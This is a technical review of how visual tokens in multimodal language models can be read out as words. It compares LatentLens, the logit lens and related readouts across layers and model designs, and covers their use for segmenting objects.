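GPT-5 judged the readings for 100 randomly chosen patches per model and layer. For each patch, it received the picture with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, along with the top five words. The patch counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, described a related concept, or named something elsewhere in the picture.

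Averaged over all 15 models and the layers tested, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with the nearest input vectors and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine controlled models, the share interpretable with LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% from the first layer to the last. With the logit lens, the share stayed below 25% in the early layers and rose to between 60% and 80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. This rise may therefore reflect the layers where the logit lens works, rather than the layers where visual tokens first resemble language.

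Even the pairings with DINOv2, which learned from pictures without any text, had high scores. This suggests that an adapter can connect an encoder to words even if the encoder wasn't trained on captions. But the DINOv2 models wrote worse captions, averaging 4.4 out of 10 for quality compared with 6.8 for the CLIP and SigLIP models. Related words at the patches therefore don't guarantee that the model describes the picture well. Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether the words they found affect the model's answers.

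### Early visual tokens resemble text from deeper layers

LatentLens also records which text layer each match came from. Visual tokens at the input usually resembled text from the middle of the model, often layers 8 to 16, rather than text from layer 1. With OLMo and SigLIP, most matches for tokens at the input came from layer 8. From about that depth, visual tokens matched text from their own layer. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest text came from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's depth. Krojer and colleagues call this pattern the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six existing models.

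A likely reason is that a word's input vector contains no information about its context and needs several layers to take it in, while the image encoder has already mixed information between patches. In the frozen language models, a text token's similarity to its own input vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while a visual token's often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* provides independent support, finding that visual tokens in LLaVA are much longer vectors than text tokens and closer in length to text states in the middle layers. A layer's update barely changes a long vector's direction, so the early layers leave visual tokens almost unchanged. The early layers also seem unnecessary for these tokens. Models retrained with visual tokens entering at layer 5 averaged 53.3 on a set of benchmarks, slightly above the original 52.7, though entry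 at layer 10 lowered the average to 51.3.

These results suggest why Venhoff and colleagues found alignment so late in the model. If a visual token at layer 3 resembles text from layer 12, an autoencoder trained on layer 3 text will represent it poorly. Their first measure also uses squared error, which grows with a vector's length, whereas LatentLens uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. A token that points in a language-like direction but is ten times too long could therefore score badly with the autoencoder and well with LatentLens. Applying the middle-layer autoencoders to rescaled visual tokens from early layers would test this explanation.

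### Why a trained correction does not help

If the logit lens fails because early states use a different format, a tuned lens might fix it. Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses for four of their pairings, using about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 pictures. The table gives the share of interpretable tokens, averaged over layers.

| Pairing | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
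| Llama 3 and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The correction raised the score slightly in one pairing and lowered it in the other three. This makes sense, because the tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, and the output at an image position doesn't have to describe the patch.

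When an image contains written text, the logit lens may decode a patch to a likely continuation of the text rather than the text itself. In one example with OLMo and CLIP, LatentLens decoded the patch showing the word "couch" as "couch", while the logit lens gave "es" or "potato", as in "couches" or "couch potato". This can happen even when the patch represents the right word, because the logit lens applies the step that predicts the next word. The example is only an illustration, but it suggests that not every strange logit lens output is a failure of vision.

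### Could captions and a lenient judge inflate the score?

The judge's criterion is lenient, because a patch passes if any of its five words matches, and a word can match by naming something outside the box. Across ten models, 65% of the matching words named something visible in the box, 19% described a related concept and 16% named something elsewhere in the picture. The related concepts included "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", which would fit many photographs.

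Krojer and colleagues checked the judge against 1,020 readings that they had labelled themselves. GPT-5 agreed with them on 84.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement expected by chance, which works out here at about 51%:

kappa = (0.844 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.68

A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.68 is fairly good, and GPT-5 applies the criterion much as the researchers do. The agreement doesn't test whether the criterion is too loose, because the human labellers used the same one.

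The same judge scored all three readouts, so a lenient judge alone can't explain why LatentLens beats the other two. The choice of corpus is a more serious concern, because Visual Genome phrases describe everyday pictures and the saved states cover only 26,862 vocabulary entries. The logit lens chooses from the full vocabulary, which includes pieces of program code and words in other languages. A random word from a caption is therefore more likely to suit a photograph than a random vocabulary entry. The judge also saw whole words from LatentLens but often saw only fragments from the other two readouts.

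Several variations on the OLMo and CLIP model help to measure this effect. All of them use the same corpus and judge.

| Version of the model | Interpretable tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3% |
| Different random seed | 72.7% |
| Linear adapter | 72.1% |
| Trained on single-sentence captions | 69.8% |
| Language model trained too | 77.8% |
| Trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" | 38.1% |
| Standard, stopped after 100 of 12,000 steps | 11.7% |

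The last row is the most reassuring because the captions and the judge produced a score of only about 12% with an almost untrained adapter. Most of the final score must therefore come from what the adapter learned.

Krojer and colleagues trained the "top" or "bottom" model only to locate a named object in the upper or lower half of the picture. None of its five nearest words overlapped with those of the standard model, and the interpretable ones were a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Still, 38% of its tokens passed, so a score in that range can come from words that barely describe a patch. The resemblance to descriptive words also isn't automatic, since an adapter trained for a different task didn't produce it.

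LatentLens works fairly well even with a small corpus. With a random 0.1% of the saved states, or about 2,500, the judge still rated 58.4% of tokens interpretable in three of the pairings, compared with 71.6% for the full set. Krojer and colleagues take this as evidence that a smaller corpus mainly makes the descriptions less precise. The result also shows that the judge accepts imprecise descriptions.

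None of these variations separates the benefit of context from the benefit of using caption vocabulary. To do that, one could limit the logit lens and the input-vector readout to the same 26,862 entries and complete their word fragments. One could also estimate chance agreement directly by showing the judge words that were retrieved for a different picture. Without these tests, the 68% is best treated as the share of tokens with a loosely related word nearby. The difference from the logit lens is convincing for early layers, where it is very large, but its exact size is uncertain.

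### Removing what all tokens share

Some of the remaining disagreements may come from the parts that vectors share, as in the dog and cat example. Krojer and colleagues originally found lower scores for some existing models, averaging only 33% to 35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In November 2026 they traced the lower scores in these two models and Qwen2-VL-7B to "hub neighbours", a few saved text states that were nearest to most visual tokens whatever the picture showed.

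To correct this, they standardised each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, separately for visual tokens and text. The scores for all three models then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across the layers. The earlier low scores had come from the method of comparison, so they were not evidence that larger models represent pictures in a less language-like way. Hubs could also raise a score if the word that keeps appearing applies to many pictures, as "background" does.

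Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, report a similar problem with the logit lens. In layers 26 to 28, patches decoded mainly to punctuation and words such as "a" and "in". The researchers took a set of captions and found their principal components, the directions along which the text vectors vary most. The leading components were nearly the same for different text datasets. They then adjusted each visual token v:

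v′ = v − Σ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

Here m is the average text vector and the kᵢ are the leading components, each of length 1. The formula gives every visual token the same value along these directions, so those directions no longer distinguish one patch from another. After the change, patches that had decoded to punctuation or "a" decoded to words such as "bench", "doorway" and "deck".

Saini and colleagues interpret this as over-alignment, meaning that the model pushes visual tokens so far towards text that general language patterns hide the visual details. Over-alignment can coexist with a modality gap, because visual tokens may share the broad directions common to all text and still lie far from the particular words that describe them. The decoded examples cover only 11 patches in four pictures. The punctuation may also have a simpler explanation, since late layers prepare the next word of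 the output, and punctuation and articles are common next words.

The adjustment also reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object, from 52.8% to 45.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 35.2% to 29.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA's captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present (75.1%, down from 77.9%), so part of its improvement may come from mentioning less overall. These results show that the shared directions affect the output, but not that they cause hallucinations by overwriting the information in the patches.

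Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, removed the shared parts from the start and found signs of alignment in the first layer of Gemma 3 4B. They subtracted the average hidden state of 100 other words from that of a word such as "Jupiter". Starting from a plain grey picture, they adjusted the pixels until the picture's visual tokens, minus those of the grey picture, pointed in the same direction as the resulting word vector. They then asked GPT-5 what the new picture showed. If text and image states were unrelated at that layer, the picture should have been unrecognisable.

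At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities and 70% of the seasons when given a hint about the category. For seasons, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. Wybitul and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound, because an unrecognisable picture may only mean that the search for suitable pixels failed.

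They compared image and text at the same layer, as Venhoff and colleagues did, but found signs of alignment in much earlier layers. The Mid-Layer Leap may therefore not fully explain why Venhoff and colleagues found alignment so late in the model. The two studies used different Gemma models, and a picture built to match a word may not behave like a photograph. Repeating the autoencoder test after subtracting the average image and text states would show how much of the difference comes from those averages.

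## Does the method carry over to other multimodal designs?

Most of the evidence comes from models built like LLaVA. In these models, each visual token corresponds to one patch, the whole picture enters the language model at its first layer, and the language model was trained on text before images. Other designs differ in at least one of these ways. The logit lens still finds relevant words in many of these designs, but the share of positions where it does so varies widely, and some adapters leave no positions that correspond to single patches. Few studies change one design choice and hold the rest fixed, so the cause of a difference between models is often uncertain.

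### Adapters that compress or merge patches

InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from 2023, has an adapter that compresses the whole picture into 32 vectors. Each vector starts as a learned "query" and uses attention to collect information from all the patches. If a query draws 40% of its content from a dog's head, 30% from the dog's body and 30% from a ball, the vector has no single position in the picture. The logit lens can still decode the vector into a word, but nobody can tell from the word alone which part of the picture it describes.

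Jiang and colleagues found that InstructBLIP's readouts distinguish objects in the picture from absent ones, as LLaVA's do. They used only LLaVA to locate objects, because its encoder keeps the match between patches and vectors. With an adapter like InstructBLIP's, the readouts therefore show which objects are in the picture but not where they are. The adapter's attention weights might show which patches each query drew on, but nobody seems to have tested combining them with the logit lens.

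Other adapters merge neighbouring patches, so each visual token still corresponds to a region of the image, but a larger one. Qwen's vision-language models turn each 2 × 2 block of patches into one visual token. For the pictures that Kitano and colleagues used, Qwen3-VL-8B had 265 visual tokens on average and Gemma-3-4B had 256, compared with LLaVA's 576. Gemma also lets the tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions inside the language model, so even the top-left token can receive information from the rest of the picture. This should make the location of a decoded word less certain, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

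Neo and colleagues repeated their object-name test on Qwen2-VL-2B. At the best layer for each picture, 6.5% of the object's positions gave the correct class word, compared with 23.7% in LLaVA-1.5. The best layer also came relatively later in Qwen2-VL-2B, at an average of 25.1 out of 29, compared with 25.7 out of 33 in LLaVA.

The merging is only one possible cause of the gap. Qwen2-VL-2B also has a much smaller language model than LLaVA, and its vocabulary has about 152,000 entries, many of them Chinese, compared with LLaVA's 32,000. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 38.5% of the top-ranked words in a related audio model were Chinese, even though all the inputs were in English. If Qwen2-VL behaves similarly, some patches may decode to the Chinese word for "dog" and count as misses. Krojer and colleagues also found large differences between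 language models attached to the same image encoders, so the language model alone could account for much of the gap.

Evidence on newer Qwen models is mixed. Kitano and colleagues found object-selective directions that become more common again near the output in LLaVA and Gemma but stay rare in Qwen3-VL-8B. This would fit with Qwen's late layers having fewer readable object names. Li and colleagues show word maps for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and give layer 32 as the clearest, but its language model has only 28 layers, so that number can't be right.

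*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) omits Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B from its layer-by-layer results because the logit lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions for them. Those results seem to concern the models' answers rather than their visual tokens. Che and colleagues used the lens to read counts at the last prompt position in the late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it doesn't fail at every depth.

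The iLens study found more encouraging results for recent open models, including Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5. Even the plain logit lens found object names in all of them. But the study's top-ten criterion was much looser than the one Neo and colleagues used, so determining whether newer models are more readable than Qwen2-VL-2B would require running the same test on both.

### Image features that enter at several layers

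Qwen3-VL also adds image information after the first layer. It follows a design called DeepStack, in which the model adds further image features to the visual tokens' hidden states:

new state = usual output of the layer + extra image features

In Qwen3-VL, the extra features come from intermediate layers of the image encoder and enter the language model after each of its first three layers. In the original DeepStack model, they come from a higher-resolution version of the image and enter after the first four.

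*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested which features decide a model's answer by giving the model two versions of one photograph. For example, the features at the input might show a red bus and the later features a blue one. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring the object only in the later features changed 63% of the answers about its colour, while recolouring it only at the input changed 5%. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring it only at the input changed 65% to 74% of the answers, and recolouring it only in the later features changed none.

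The influence of later features can depend on image quality. In artificial pictures of stripes, conflicting later features changed 20% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers when the pictures were sharp and 81% when they were slightly blurred.

Adding new image features at several layers makes a patch harder to interpret. A word that appears at layer 2 may come from the new features rather than the old ones. A hidden state can also combine two sources of information about the same property, only one of which affects the answer. Normally both sources come from the same picture, so they should mostly agree. The design doesn't prevent readouts in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the last features enter after layer 3 of 36, long before object names become readable with the logit lens.

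Du and colleagues measured answers and their probabilities but did not decode patches. Applying the logit lens to their mismatched pictures would show whether the decoded colour follows the same source as the answer. No one seems to have compared the readouts in otherwise identical models with and without the extra features either.

### Words from video frames

A video model receives its frames as one long sequence of visual tokens. *CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL on clips of people handling everyday objects. It kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the original clip and wrongly when the object was masked.

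They applied the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the object's outline box and scored the target word, which could be an object or an action, in two ways:

- The correspondence rate is the share of these tokens for which the target word, or a piece of it, ranks first.
- The answer probability is the target word's probability averaged over these tokens. If the vocabulary splits the word into pieces, their probabilities are added.

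Suppose four tokens cover a towel and their top words are "towel", "towel", "bed" and "the". The correspondence rate is 50%. If "towel" has probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 at the four positions, the answer probability is 0.3.

Both scores stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle to late layers and then levelled off. In the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, the rise began around layer 40. So object and action words appear late in video models, much as object names do in LLaVA-1.5.

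Zhang and colleagues also replaced visual tokens with an average token, as Neo and colleagues had done for single images. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct in the video-trained 7-billion-parameter models.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | LLaVA-NeXT: open question | LLaVA-NeXT: yes/no | LLaVA-OneVision: open question | LLaVA-OneVision: yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
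| High-norm (13) | 98.0 | 98.2 | 90.3 | 96.9 |
| Random (900) | 89.3 | 98.4 | 90.4 | 97.1 |
| Object (354) | 17.3 | 62.3 | 60.8 | 78.8 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours (634) | 7.4 | 44.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

The object's own tokens matter far more than a larger number of random ones, especially in LLaVA-NeXT. Zhang and colleagues write that the 34-billion-parameter models closely mirror these results. However, the yes/no answers of the video-trained version follow a different pattern. Replacing 13 high-norm tokens left 1.8% of those answers correct, compared with 11.7% after replacing the object's tokens. Replacing 100 random tokens left 29.7% correct, and so did replacing 900. If the damage came from missing visual information, replacing 900 tokens should have done more harm than replacing 100, so the average token used as the replacement may itself disrupt this model.

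Another test replaced an object's visual tokens with the input vector of its name, such as "towel". In one case this raised accuracy on open questions from 17.3% to 82.9%. The language model can evidently use a word at those positions, but the result doesn't show that the original visual tokens resembled the word.

In video, a word decoded from one frame may describe an earlier moment, a problem that single images don't have. In a clip of someone standing up, one position still decoded to words related to "sitting" after the movement had begun, and only gradually changed to "standing". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models describe frames one at a time and don't represent the change itself. Another possible explanation is the causal mask, which lets tokens in later frames attend to earlier ones, so they may pick up "sitting" from them.

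### Models trained on images and text from the start

All the models above add images to a language model already trained on text. Chameleon and Emu3 were instead trained from scratch on images and text together. They represent a picture as a sequence of discrete codes for small visual details, and can generate pictures by predicting these codes. An end-of-image token separates the picture from the text that follows.

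Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, found that image and text vectors stay further apart in Chameleon and Emu3 than in LLaVA-OneVision. In Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between them was below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3 it fell from about 0.2 to 0, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rose from about 0.2 to 0.5.

They then stopped the text from attending either to the end-of-image token or to all the image tokens before it. The table shows scores on questions about pictures (VQAv2), two captioning datasets, and a test with pictures of animals. The animal score is the share of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours, measured by the model's output states, that show the same kind of animal.

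| Model | Hidden from the text | Questions | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Chameleon-7B | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chameleon-7B | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Emu3 | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
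| Emu3 | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon, hiding the end-of-image token did more damage than hiding all the image tokens, because that one token had already collected much of the picture's content. LLaVA-OneVision hardly used the end-of-image token. Emu3 falls in between, since hiding the image tokens hurt its answers to questions more than hiding the end-of-image token did. Questions often concern a detail, so Emu3 may still draw details directly from the image patches.

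Serra and colleagues also copied the end-of-image state from a picture of one animal into the model's run on a picture of another. Chameleon then favoured the copied animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in 75%, but the change had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

A blank patch map from Chameleon would therefore be weak evidence that the model missed an object. After about layer 10, its image tokens hold less and less information about the type of animal, while the end-of-image token keeps it. This fits the weak logit lens results that Wu and colleagues got on Chameleon's patches. Decoding the end-of-image token might work better, but it would give words for the whole picture without their locations. Serra and colleagues did not use the logit lens, and there seems to be no published test of using it on that token. The patches still matter in the earlier layers, because the end-of-image token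 has to get its information from them.

Generating pictures doesn't seem to cause this pattern by itself. Janus and VILA-U can also generate pictures, but they started from pretrained language models and behaved like LLaVA-OneVision. Chameleon and Emu3 were both trained from scratch and both use low-level image codes, so the comparison can't separate those two possible causes. Further training can also change the pattern. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the models with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, they learned to do almost as well without it.

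### What speech and other sounds add

Research on speech offers a more controlled test of training from scratch. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studies models that split speech into discrete units and predict the next one. Some are also trained on interleaved data, in which a sentence switches between written words and speech units. None of them learns to transcribe speech directly.

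The table gives the share of spoken words that appeared in the logit lens's top ten at any layer and position within the word. All four models use the Llama 3.2 3B architecture.

| Starting point | Training data | Readable words |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on text | Speech, text and interleaved | 48.8% |
| Pretrained on text | Speech and text | 3.8% |
| Pretrained on text | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random weights | Speech, text and interleaved | 2.2% |

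Words became readable only when the model had both a text-trained starting point and data that connected speech with text. When interleaved data made up five sixths of the training data instead of one third, the share fell to 2.7%. Images may behave differently because, unlike recorded speech, they have no exact transcript. Still, the last row supports the idea that training from scratch contributes to Chameleon's weak readouts.

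The decoded output also depends on the layer. In a Llama-based model, speech positions decoded mostly to text from about layer 2 to layer 25, then to speech units in the last few layers, where the model prepares its next output. Chameleon and Emu3 also learned to predict image codes, so words may be harder to find in their last layers.

Fan and colleagues tested whether the words decoded for general sounds come from the recording. They changed only the sound given to Qwen3-Omni-30B, keeping the written question and its four options the same. They took the option whose first vocabulary entry ranked highest at any audio position in the middle layers. This gave the right answer 40.0% of the time with the real recording, 32.2% with a different recording of the same type and 21.8% with silence, where chance is 25%. The sound clearly affects the readout, but the signal is modest. The correct answer's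 median rank was 2,297, and only 4% to 30% of audio positions carried the relevant concept in the clips they examined.

In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found meaningful words mainly in the last five layers of the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They looked only at the top word, whereas Fan and colleagues used ranks, which can improve long before a word reaches first place. Words for sound sources, such as "engine" and "horse", appeared more consistently than words for actions, such as "neighing", and words for other properties of a sound were rare. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) also found transcript words inside two other speech models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio.

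Some new models have no separate encoder. *Gemma-4-12B* cuts raw audio into 40-millisecond pieces and passes each through a single linear map, so the language model's own layers do the processing that an encoder would otherwise do. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) examines its audio tokens with trained probes. No one seems to have tested the logit lens on such a model, with either sound or images. Words would probably become readable in later layers than in a model with an encoder, since the first layers start from almost unprocessed input.

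## Can patch-by-patch decoding locate and segment objects?

The emoji lens shows the top class for each patch. To find a particular object, we can instead compare the score of its name across all the patches, which gives a heatmap. Jiang and colleagues used such heatmaps to segment objects, or mark the pixels that belong to them, even though LLaVA has no direct training in segmentation.

### From a word to an outline

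Their method has five steps:

1. LLaVA names the object in the picture.
2. The logit lens gives the probability of that word at each of the 576 visual tokens, at every layer. Each token keeps its highest value over the layers.
3. If the vocabulary splits the word into pieces, the method averages the values for the pieces.
4. Software arranges the 576 values in a 24 × 24 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the input picture, 336 pixels a side.
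5. Every pixel above a chosen threshold counts as part of the object.

Taking each patch's highest value across layers helps when a word becomes readable at different depths in different patches. However, a spurious high value at one layer is then enough to mark a patch.

The grid limits the outline's precision because each square of 14 × 14 pixels gets only one score. If the original photograph was 1,344 pixels wide, each square covers 56 × 56 of its pixels.

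The grid limits accuracy most for small objects. If an object is 70 pixels wide and 70 high, and its edges run through the middle of the grid squares, the best possible choice of whole squares has an overlap score (intersection over union, explained below) of only 73%. For an object 280 pixels a side, the best possible score is 91%. Smooth enlargement can place an edge inside a square, but it can only estimate the edge's position from the neighbouring scores.

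### How to score an outline

Suppose a picture has 100 pixels and the object covers 20 of them. A map marks 25 pixels, 15 of which are on the object. Three measures are common:

- **Pixel accuracy** is the share of pixels with the correct label. Here 15 object pixels and 70 background pixels are correct, so it is 85%.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** divides the pixels that are both marked and on the object by the pixels that are either. Here it is 15/30, or 50%. The mean over classes or pictures is mIoU.
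- **Average precision** doesn't depend on one threshold. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are on the object (15/25, or 60%), and recall is the share of the object that the map marks (15/20, or 75%). Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the average of the precision values as recall goes from 0 to 100%, and mAP is its mean over pictures or classes.

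Pixel accuracy can be misleading when objects are small. A map that marked nothing would have 80% accuracy in this example, but its IoU for the object would be 0.

### LLaVA's maps against CLIP's

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet-segmentation, a set of ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. They compared it with LLaVA's raw attention from the generated words to each visual token. They also tested two methods that use only CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder. One of these, by Gandelsman and colleagues, measures how much evidence for a class each patch contributes to CLIP's output.

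| Method | Part of the model | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | CLIP | 69.81 | 45.19 | 77.30 |
| Patch contributions | CLIP | 75.57 | 53.60 | 80.22 |
| Raw attention | LLaVA | 67.28 | 39.27 | 73.96 |
| Logit lens | LLaVA | 76.16 | 54.26 | 79.90 |

The logit lens scores 15 mIoU points higher than LLaVA's raw attention. Jiang and colleagues also report a relative improvement of 8.03% in mAP, which is an absolute difference of about 6 percentage points.

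The results are much closer in the comparison with CLIP, with the logit lens 0.66 points ahead on mIoU and 0.32 points behind on mAP. Gaps this small could easily reverse on another set of images. The language model therefore seems to add very little to CLIP's information about an object's location. It mostly preserves this information and makes it readable as a word. The comparison isn't entirely even, because LLaVA has to name the object itself, while the CLIP method normally starts from the dataset's class name.

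Good segmentation doesn't require a language model. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports 77.2% pixel accuracy for zero-shot segmentation with DeiT, an ordinary image classifier.

### Pictures with several objects

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) notes that interpretability methods for segmentation have concentrated on ImageNet-segmentation. When an image has one main object, a map can score well by separating foreground from background, regardless of which word it is meant to locate. Scoring the map for a wrong word would show how much this contributes to the score.

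Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, ran a harder test on 512 COCO photographs with an average of just over two object categories each. They made a separate map for each category and scored visual tokens instead of pixels, which takes the grid's coarseness out of the result. They also tried to improve on the logit lens. First they found the attention heads that Qwen3-VL uses to transcribe words printed in a picture. When they forced these heads to attend to a bird's wing, the model produced "feathers", so the heads can also name things that aren't text. They then added up the matrices that determine what these heads output, and applied the sum L to each visual token before unembedding:

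scores = W · Norm(L · h)

They call this the verbalization lens. As a control, they built the same kind of matrix from random heads.

| Readout | Qwen3-VL-8B: mIoU | Qwen3-VL-8B: mAP | Qwen3-VL-2B: mIoU | Qwen3-VL-2B: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 16.1 | 37.4 | 22.3 | 46.2 |
| Random heads | 16.7 | 30.2 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| Verbalization lens | 19.0 | 40.7 | 24.9 | 46.3 |

These scores are very low. The objects cover 15.7% of the tokens, so a map that marked every token would have an mIoU of about 16%. The logit lens in the 8-billion-parameter model scores barely higher than that.

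Its mAP is well above chance, though, since a random ordering of the tokens would also give about 16%. So the object's tokens do tend to outrank the others, and the difficulty seems to be choosing the threshold. Feucht and colleagues used one threshold for every picture and every word. For the logit lens in the larger model, the best threshold was a probability of 0.03%. If "toilet" typically reaches high probabilities and "person" very low ones, no single threshold will suit both.

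The choice of word also affects which objects the verbalization lens marks. In a picture with a mobile phone and a landline, the lens marked both for "phone". The Chinese word for a mobile phone marked only the mobile, and a Chinese word used mostly for landlines marked only the landline.

Some applications need only a rough location. *VisLens* (2026) trains a tuned lens on visual tokens and produces one heatmap per phrase to find the object a question refers to in a high-resolution picture. The base model stays frozen, and for an 8-billion-parameter model, the trained part is about 0.05% of the model's size.

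### Why the maps go wrong

One reason is that words compete for probability. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so if "skier" has 90% at some patch, "person" can have at most 10%. Jiang and colleagues checked 55,988 COCO patches and found the correct class among the top three for 92.0% of the patches on toilets but only 0.5% of those on people. They suggest that patches on people decode to more specific words, such as "doctor" or "girl". The overall rate was 32.7%, but it would be about 41% without the patches on people, which make up a fifth of the total.

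Names that the vocabulary splits into pieces can also produce false matches. If "toothbrush" became "tooth" and "brush", for example, a patch showing a paintbrush could score highly on "brush". Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that pieces shared by several words add noise. Feucht and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only the 56 of COCO's 80 categories that have a single vocabulary entry.

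High-norm tokens can distort a map in two ways. First, a word's score grows with the length of the patch's vector, and softmax magnifies the effect (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026, *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*). Suppose two words have scores of 0.5 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 62%. If the vector were ten times longer, the scores would be 5 and 0, and the probability would be 99%. A few patches with long vectors can dominate a heatmap even if they have nothing to do with the word.

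This argument applies in full only if the readout omits the model's final normalisation, as the formula in their paper does, because normalisation cancels differences in length.

The second way concerns content, and normalisation can't correct it. Feucht and colleagues suggest that their low scores are partly due to high-norm tokens that describe the whole picture, and they show a possible example, a token that decodes to "outdoors".

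Information also moves between positions inside CLIP, so a patch of lawn can pick up "dog" there. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) instead attribute the problem to mixing between visual tokens and text inside the language model. But in the order they describe, the image comes before the question, so the causal mask prevents visual tokens from attending to the question, and this mixing can't be the main cause.

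Their analysis of the training signal is more convincing. The ordinary loss covers only text positions, so the gradient at the last layer's visual tokens is zero. Visual tokens in earlier layers receive a signal through attention, but it can be weak because most patches get little attention from the text.

### Training patches to decode to their object's word

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki proposed Logit Lens Loss in February 2026 to supply the missing signal. It uses pictures in which annotators have drawn a box around an object. For the object's word, the loss is

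L = average over patches in the box of −log p(word) + average over all other patches of −log(1 − p(word))

where p(word) is the logit lens probability at the last layer. A patch in the box costs 4.6 if the probability is 1% and only 0.1 if it is 90%. A patch outside the box costs 2.3 if the probability is 90%. Because each group has its own average, an object that covers five patches counts as much as the other 571.

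For a phrase such as "a woman in a blue shirt", they apply the loss to "woman", "blue" and "shirt" separately and average the results. These targets conflict because three words can't all have a high probability at the same patch. The best compromise would give each about 33%.

They added this loss, with a weight of 0.5, to the ordinary loss on the answer's words. The training data combined LLaVA's instruction data with RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, three sets of COCO photographs with phrases that each describe one particular object. They froze the unembedding matrix and almost all of the image encoder, and trained the connection between the encoder and the language model together with small matrices added to the language model's layers.

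On RefCOCO, the thresholded maps scored 59.4 in the original LLaVA-1.5-7B and 63.2 in the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Fine-tuning on the ordinary loss alone raised these scores to 61.2 and 65.1. Adding the new loss raised them to 67.8 and 71.2, so it accounted for most of the improvement.

The training also improved the models' ordinary text output. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki asked the models to give the coordinates of objects in 1,500 pictures from another dataset. LLaVA's median error fell from 13.6 to 9.2 pixels, and Qwen's from 7.1 to 6.3. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced them only to about 13.0 and 7.0. On POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", Qwen's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 93.9% after training on similar questions, compared with 90.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training only on the RefCOCO datasets raised Qwen's accuracy to just 87.9%. Performance on general question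 answering stayed about the same.

The maps still have trouble with crowded scenes. In one example, several people fill much of the picture, and the map doesn't fully cover them.

### Scoring by angle

In October 2026, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki replaced the probability with the cosine of the angle between a visual token's last-layer state h and the word's row w in the unembedding matrix:

R = (w · h) / (‖w‖ ‖h‖)

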